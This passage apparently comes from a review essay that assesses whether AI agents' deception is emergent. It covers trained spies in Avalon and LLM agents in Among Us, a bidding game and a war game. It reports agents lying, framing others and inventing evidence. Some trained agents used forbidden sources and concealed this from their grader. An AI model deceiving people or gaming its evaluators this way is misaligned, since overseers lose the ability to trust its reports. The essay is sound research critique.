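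In one reported game, the impostor stayed close to a crewmate, tried to freeze it and missed. The others apparently couldn't tell which of the two had fired, and they jailed the crewmate. When the impostor tried again and missed, the intended victim voted for it. The impostor voted for its accuser, then switched to another crewmate, but lost.

Jailing any crewmate brings the impostor closer to winning, so it would have reason to vote for one even if nobody could see its vote. Its votes are therefore not necessarily false accusations. Researchers could test whether they are by training new impostors with secret ballots. If impostors switched votes to follow or lead the others only when the votes were public, the case for deception would be much stronger.

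### Spies that need to deceive

In Avalon, hidden roles matter much more than in Rescue the General. The five-player version has two spies and three members of the resistance. In each round, a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes on it. Any spy on the team can secretly make the mission fail, and the first side to win three missions wins. The spies depend on deception to win, because if the roles were public, the three resistance members could use their majority to approve only teams without spies, and the spies would lose every time.

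We can calculate how much deception is worth in some of these games. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) gives exact solutions for several versions of Avalon with up to six players. In its solution for five players without special roles, the spies win about 70% of games when both sides play as well as possible.

Sane and colleagues trained agents from scratch on nearly the same game and on Rescue the General. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning, the bonus of Aitchison and colleagues, and a new method, D-BOS. D-BOS does not reward deception. It trains a critic to estimate how much game reward will follow if the other players hold certain beliefs about the agent, then adjusts the policy towards actions that should produce, a few steps later, the beliefs that lead to more reward. A spy might therefore learn to hide its role from the resistance while letting its partner recognise it.

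The table gives the win rates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Training | Red in Rescue the General | Spies in Avalon |
|---|---|---|
| Game rewards only | 10.1% (4.2) | 34.3% (3.2) |
| With the bonus for misleading | 4.7% (1.1) | 24.3% (9.8) |
| D-BOS, one step ahead | 18.5% (7.3) | 36.3% (11.0) |
| D-BOS, three steps ahead | 20.5% (13.8) | 42.3% (8.8) |
| D-BOS, five steps ahead | 6.6% (1.6) | 41.3% (3.9) |
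| D-BOS, one step ahead, with a separate estimate of each observer's view | – | 55.7% (4.8) |

The Avalon results suggest that deception is hard to learn. Spies trained on game rewards alone won about half as often as good play would allow, even though hiding their role would have helped them win. The best version of D-BOS closed more than half of that gap. Its spies won 49%, 53% and 65% of games in three runs, while spies trained by ordinary learning never won more than 40%. But Sane and colleagues tested agents only against others from the same training, so the results don't show whether these spies would do as well against agents trained separately.

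The results for Rescue the General are much less certain, because the errors are so large that the difference between ordinary learning and D-BOS could easily be chance. The drop with the bonus, which seems to contradict the higher score that Aitchison and colleagues found, could easily be chance too. A win rate and an average score can also move in different directions, for example if red loses more slowly or kills more players before it loses.

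Sane and colleagues argue that the bonus makes agents so cautious that observers detect their deception, but their win rates can't show this. A simpler explanation in Avalon is that the bonus rewards a spy for staying hidden even when it would do better to reveal itself. A spy that never sabotages a mission looks exactly like a member of the resistance, but it also helps the resistance win.

They also call the bonus short-sighted because the program calculates it separately at each step, but this criticism is less convincing. If the observer follows Bayes' rule, the bonuses over a game add up to log(b₀/b_T), where b₀ and b_T are the probabilities the observer assigns to the player's true role at the start and end. So, apart from discounting, an agent that maximises the total is already planning for the observer's final belief. The bonus is flawed because it always pushes this belief in the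 same direction.

An earlier program, DeepRole, learned to play Avalon well without any reward for deception. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) reports that DeepRole, trained by self-play, outperformed human players both as a teammate and as an opponent. In a version of the game with two special roles, it keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible role assignments and rules out any that contradict what has happened. It then searches ahead using counterfactual regret minimisation, a method used in many poker programs. Neural networks estimate how good each position is for every player, given those probabilities.

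DeepRole already had much of what a plain policy network has to learn, including the fact that actions change what other players believe. Its success fits the view that deception is hard to find by trial and error, but it doesn't show that a plain network would eventually find it. *RLupus* (2021), a version of Werewolf in which one side learns and the other follows fixed rules, couldn't show this either, because deception and detection can't develop together when only one side learns.

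The evidence from DeepRole and D-BOS also has a gap, because a spy can win without fooling anyone if the resistance plays badly. Mirakhor (2026) makes the same point about language models playing Among Us, which can have high win rates without deceiving other players. Researchers could test whether the spies trained by Sane and colleagues deceive the resistance by adding a role-predicting network to each resistance player, as in *Hidden Agenda*, and checking whether it assigns more probability to the wrong roles just before the resistance approves a mission with a spy on it.

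## Deception among language-model agents

The spies that Sane and colleagues trained for Avalon started with random parameters, so anything they learned about hiding a role came from the game. An agent built on a language model starts with a neural network that has already learned to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, including crime novels, advice on bluffing and probably discussions of the games that researchers use as tests. When such an agent lies, it may have discovered that lying wins, or may be copying what people do in the same position.

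To tell whether agents discovered deception during an experiment or recalled it from earlier training, we need to know what could change them during the experiment. In most studies nothing could, because the researchers only wrote a prompt giving the model its role, goal and situation, and recorded what it did. In one study the agents also rewrote their own instructions after playing. Only a few researchers have changed the model's parameters by reinforcement learning, the method used in the experiments described so far.

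### Impostors who know only the rules

Among Us works much like *Hidden Agenda*, except that impostors kill crewmates instead of freezing them, and players discuss who did it before they vote to eject a suspect. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 language models play 2,054 text-based games of Among Us, each with five crewmates and two impostors. The prompts explained the rules without suggesting lies or giving examples of them, but impostors still made up alibis and blamed others.

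The researchers scored lying in a separate set of 400 games between two open models, Llama 3.3 and Phi-4. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, rated every step from 1 to 10 for lying (intentionally stating something false) and for deception (any statement or action meant to mislead for gain, even a true one). Crewmates almost never lied by this measure, which suggests that the impostors' false statements were not just factual errors, since a model would make those in both roles. But GPT-4o-mini received the context of the game with each step, so it may have known who the impostor was.

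The comparison between all 18 models uses a different measure, "Deception Elo", which is an Elo rating like the one for the simulated footballers but counts only games played as an impostor. What players said does not affect it. If an impostor and the crewmates it faces have equal ratings, for example, a win adds 16 points to the impostor's rating, whether it told ten lies or none. Impostors also win if the game reaches 50 steps, so slow crewmates can raise an impostor's Deception Elo. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning had higher ratings as impostors but not as crewmates. They concluded that such models are better at producing deception than at detecting it, but the ratings show only that the models are better at winning as impostors.

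A more direct result comes from Phi-4's internal activity. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from this activity whether the model was following an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They then applied the probe to Among Us without retraining it. Given one deceptive and one non-deceptive step, it ranked the deceptive one higher about 99% of the time. We would expect this if an impostor were playing a dishonest character of a kind the model knew from text, but also if the probe had simply picked up which player was the impostor, since the label "deceptive" nearly coincides with that role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this kind of problem.

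They also concede that the models were probably trained on text about Among Us, and that the game requires deception to win. They argue that the models can't simply copy a lie, because each one has to fit the situation. That is a reasonable answer to doubts about the models' ability to deceive, but it doesn't help much in establishing where the ability came from, since a model could learn deception from text and still make up new lies.

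Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, found little outright lying. They ran 1,100 games with one model, Llama 3.2, and used Google's Gemini to sort deceptive utterances into types. Equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk that misleads while staying technically true, made up 91.2% of these utterances, and false statements made up 2.2%. None of the types reliably predicted who won. The researchers suggest that safety training penalises plain falsehoods but leaves room for evasion.

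Much of this equivocation may not be deception. It also dominated among crewmates, who had no role to hide, and an innocent player with nothing to report would say something like "I was near Storage but didn't really see anything". Two human coders agreed with each other only 73% of the time on a sample of 50 utterances. Equivocation rose with the number of ejections. Milkowski and Weninger read this as a response to suspicion, but games with more ejections also have more meetings and therefore more talk of every kind.

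All these lies are verbal. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports that in *Hoodwinked*, an earlier text game, stronger models deceived better mainly by arguing more persuasively, not by acting differently. The paper moves Among Us into a three-dimensional world where agents can also mislead by what they do.

### Announced attacks that never came

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a sustainability game in which agents could succeed without deceiving anyone. Twenty agents, all running on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, build industry and military strength for up to 40 turns and can attack their neighbours. Industry and arms use up a shared biosphere, and if it runs out, everyone loses. The researchers misled the agents by telling them that green industry could restore the biosphere. Each turn, an agent can announce whom it will attack next turn, or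 that it will attack nobody.

After 96 exploratory runs, one for each combination of settings, Bhandary and colleagues ran a main batch and compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents did on the following turn. Any mismatch counted as a lie. The rate was 44% when the prompt said nothing about lying and 65% when it gave permission. There were three kinds of mismatch:

- In a *bluff*, the agent announced an attack and then attacked nobody.
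- In a *diversion*, it announced one target and attacked another. Permission doubled these, from 17% of announcements to 34%.
- In a *backstab*, it promised peace and then attacked. These stayed between about 0.4% and 2%.

The 44% figure may include cases where an agent announced its plan sincerely and then changed it. Suppose agent A has six military blocks and B has four, and A announces an attack on B that it intends to carry out. B responds by building up to eight. A would now lose, so it stays at home, and the scoring counts this as a bluff. If A attacks a weaker neighbour instead, the scoring counts it as a diversion. Backstabs are harder to explain in this way, but there were hardly any.

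The rise from 44% to 65% is better evidence of lying, because agents without permission to lie could change their minds too. But the prompt had suggested that extra dishonesty, so we can be most confident about the lies that the researchers invited.

Another result makes deliberate deception less likely as the main cause of the mismatches. In some runs, each agent could see how truthful its neighbours had been. An agent that lies to influence others should lie less once they can see its record, yet the overall mismatch rate hardly changed. Bhandary and colleagues could separate lies from changed plans by privately asking each agent, as it made its announcement, what it intended to do. They could also check whether false announcements led neighbours to act in ways that helped the announcing agent.

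### Bidders who rewrite their own instructions

A prompted agent doesn't learn from one game to the next. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their strategy, and claim that competition makes deception emerge spontaneously. Two bidders compete for a contract. Each has a private profile of its skills, costs and speed, and the client sees only what the bidders say about themselves. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wants a website for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder is within budget but needs 21 days, and the other can meet the deadline but charges $6,500.

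The revision works as follows:

1. An agent plays a session of up to five rounds and learns whether it won.
2. It writes an analysis of why it won or lost.
3. It rewrites its own instructions in the light of that analysis. The network's parameters stay the same.

GPT-4o played the client and also audited each statement against the bidder's private profile. Its judgements of which statements were deceptive agreed well with those of two human experts (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This scoring is the clearest in any of these studies because the profile defines what is true. Ying and colleagues repeated each condition three times. The table shows the results when the prompt gave no permission to deceive.

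| Model | Contracts won, before → after | Sessions with a falsehood | Turns with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

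All six models used more falsehoods after revising their instructions, and all won more often. But at least 84% of sessions already contained a falsehood before any revision, so revision increased a habit the agents already had. Ying and colleagues call deception "evolutionarily stable", which means that once everyone uses it, a few agents that try something else do worse. Testing that would require adding some honest agents to a population of deceivers and following them over many generations, but these agents revised their instructions only once.

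The "before" figures are also hard to reconcile with the procedure. They match the results of sessions in which each bidder made a single proposal. A one-turn session contains a falsehood exactly when that turn does, so the "before" figures in the last two columns should be the same, but they differ. The client was instructed to choose one of the two bidders, yet no model won more than 12% of these contracts in either position. It would be unwise to rely on the size of the improvement.

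Before revising their instructions, some agents received advice to win honestly. Ying and colleagues report that these agents could still win, with Gemini taking every contract, but that they needed "higher rhetorical intensity", which the paper measures as the number of distinct deceptive claims per session. The advised agents made more than five such claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without the advice, although they deceived in fewer of their turns. Because they made more deceptive claims, we can't use their results to judge how well honesty competes.

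The agents' written reflections suggest that many of the falsehoods were deliberate. Gemini recorded a decision to deceive in 80% of turns, and after revising freely, agents identified all of their own deceptive statements that the auditor had found. However, Ying and colleagues collected these reflections only where the prompt had allowed deception.

### Crewmates who invent evidence

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* most resembles the other experiments in this literature, because its agents learned by trial and error against opponents that were also learning. The researchers trained RWKV, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times from different random seeds. Four crewmates and one imposter played a version of Among Us on a grid of rooms, and each player could speak twice in a discussion.

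Winning alone gave the agents little guidance on what to say, so the researchers also rewarded each message by its effect. Before and after it, the program asked every living crewmate whom it would vote for. The reward for a crewmate that had just spoken was

r = B_after − B_before,

where B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true imposter. If three crewmates give 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 after it, B rises from 0.9 to 1.4 and the speaker earns 0.5. When the imposter speaks, the sign is reversed, so the same change would cost it 0.5.

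The imposters learned to accuse other crewmates in turn, and crewmates who hadn't seen the killing sometimes believed them. The reward specifies this deception, much as Aitchison and colleagues' bonus did for the red player, so it isn't emergent in the working sense. Untrained imposters also shifted blame, though less, so training seems to have strengthened something the model could already do. The researchers attribute the untrained imposters' blame-shifting to the model's tendency to imitate the players who have just spoken.

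More surprisingly, the crewmates often made up evidence and said whatever was most likely to persuade the others to eject the real imposter. They were rewarded for moving the others towards the truth about who the imposter was, whether or not the reasons they gave were true. A listener could therefore end up with a false belief about who had left which room but a more accurate one about whom to vote for. This still fits Bond and Robinson's definition of deception, because the false message benefits the sender.

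The main weakness is that the researchers describe these lies without counting them, which they could do from the game's records of who was where. The lies could also be a side effect of training. To preserve the model's command of language, the researchers trained it to predict its next observation as well, and they note that this made its messages resemble observations. A sentence such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)" might therefore appear whether or not Green had left, and the reward would reinforce it whenever it convinced someone. The researchers also trained crewmates without the reward for persuasion. If those crewmates invented less evidence, the reward was probably responsible.

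Training can also lead a language model to deceive whoever grades its work. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained three small open models to succeed at tasks and report that deception rose to nearly 100%. They explain that the grader sees only the outcome, so any improper step that improves the outcome earns reward. Their figures support this for a search task, where nearly every trained agent used a source it was not supposed to, though only a minority concealed it. But in a role-playing task, deception fell during training for two of the three models. These agents deceived an evaluator rather than other learning agents, so the result is evidence about what reward can produce, not about what agents teach one another.

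### Which of these lies are emergent

Under the working definition of emergence, training data can specify behaviour just as a reward can, and language models are trained on human writing of all kinds. It therefore matters whether the agents already behaved deceptively before they learned anything from the experiment.

| Behaviour | Did the reward or prompt ask for it? | Was it there before any learning? |
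|---|---|---|
| Impostors' lies in Among Us | No, but the game requires deception | The agents never learned |
| False announcements without permission | No | The agents never learned |
| Falsehoods in bids | No | Yes, in at least 84% of sessions |
| Trained imposters shifting blame | Yes | Yes, but less |
| Crewmates inventing evidence | No | Untrained crewmates invented details, but without a clear purpose |

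Only the crewmates' evidence has a good claim to be emergent. The researchers call this behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game and want to train for truthfulness in future, so it also fits Altmann and colleagues' second account, in which agents satisfy what the designer wrote but not what the designer wanted. Li and colleagues' search agents fit that account as well. The prompted agents fail even the surprise test, at least for an observer who remembers what language models are trained on, because a model trained on text about Among Us would be expected to deceive when playing the impostor.

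Where these agents learned to lie doesn't affect whether they can mislead one another, or us. But it does matter for the claim by Ying and colleagues and Bhandary and colleagues that deception arises from competition or from interaction between agents. One could object that it is unfair to discount recalled lies, because people learn to lie from other people and we still consider those lies their own. That is a good reason not to dismiss recalled lies, but it doesn't show that competition or interaction caused them.

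Researchers could test whether training teaches agents new ways to deceive by inventing a game with no close counterpart in human writing, in which only an unfamiliar lie helps an agent win. They could then measure how often agents tell that lie before and after training. Language models can learn unfamiliar strategies. When all the crewmates trained together in the RWKV experiments, they sometimes learned to stay silent during discussions and vote out whoever spoke, which was always the imposter. This strategy isn't deception, and it fails if the imposter also stays silent, but the model is unlikely to have learned it from text about how people play.
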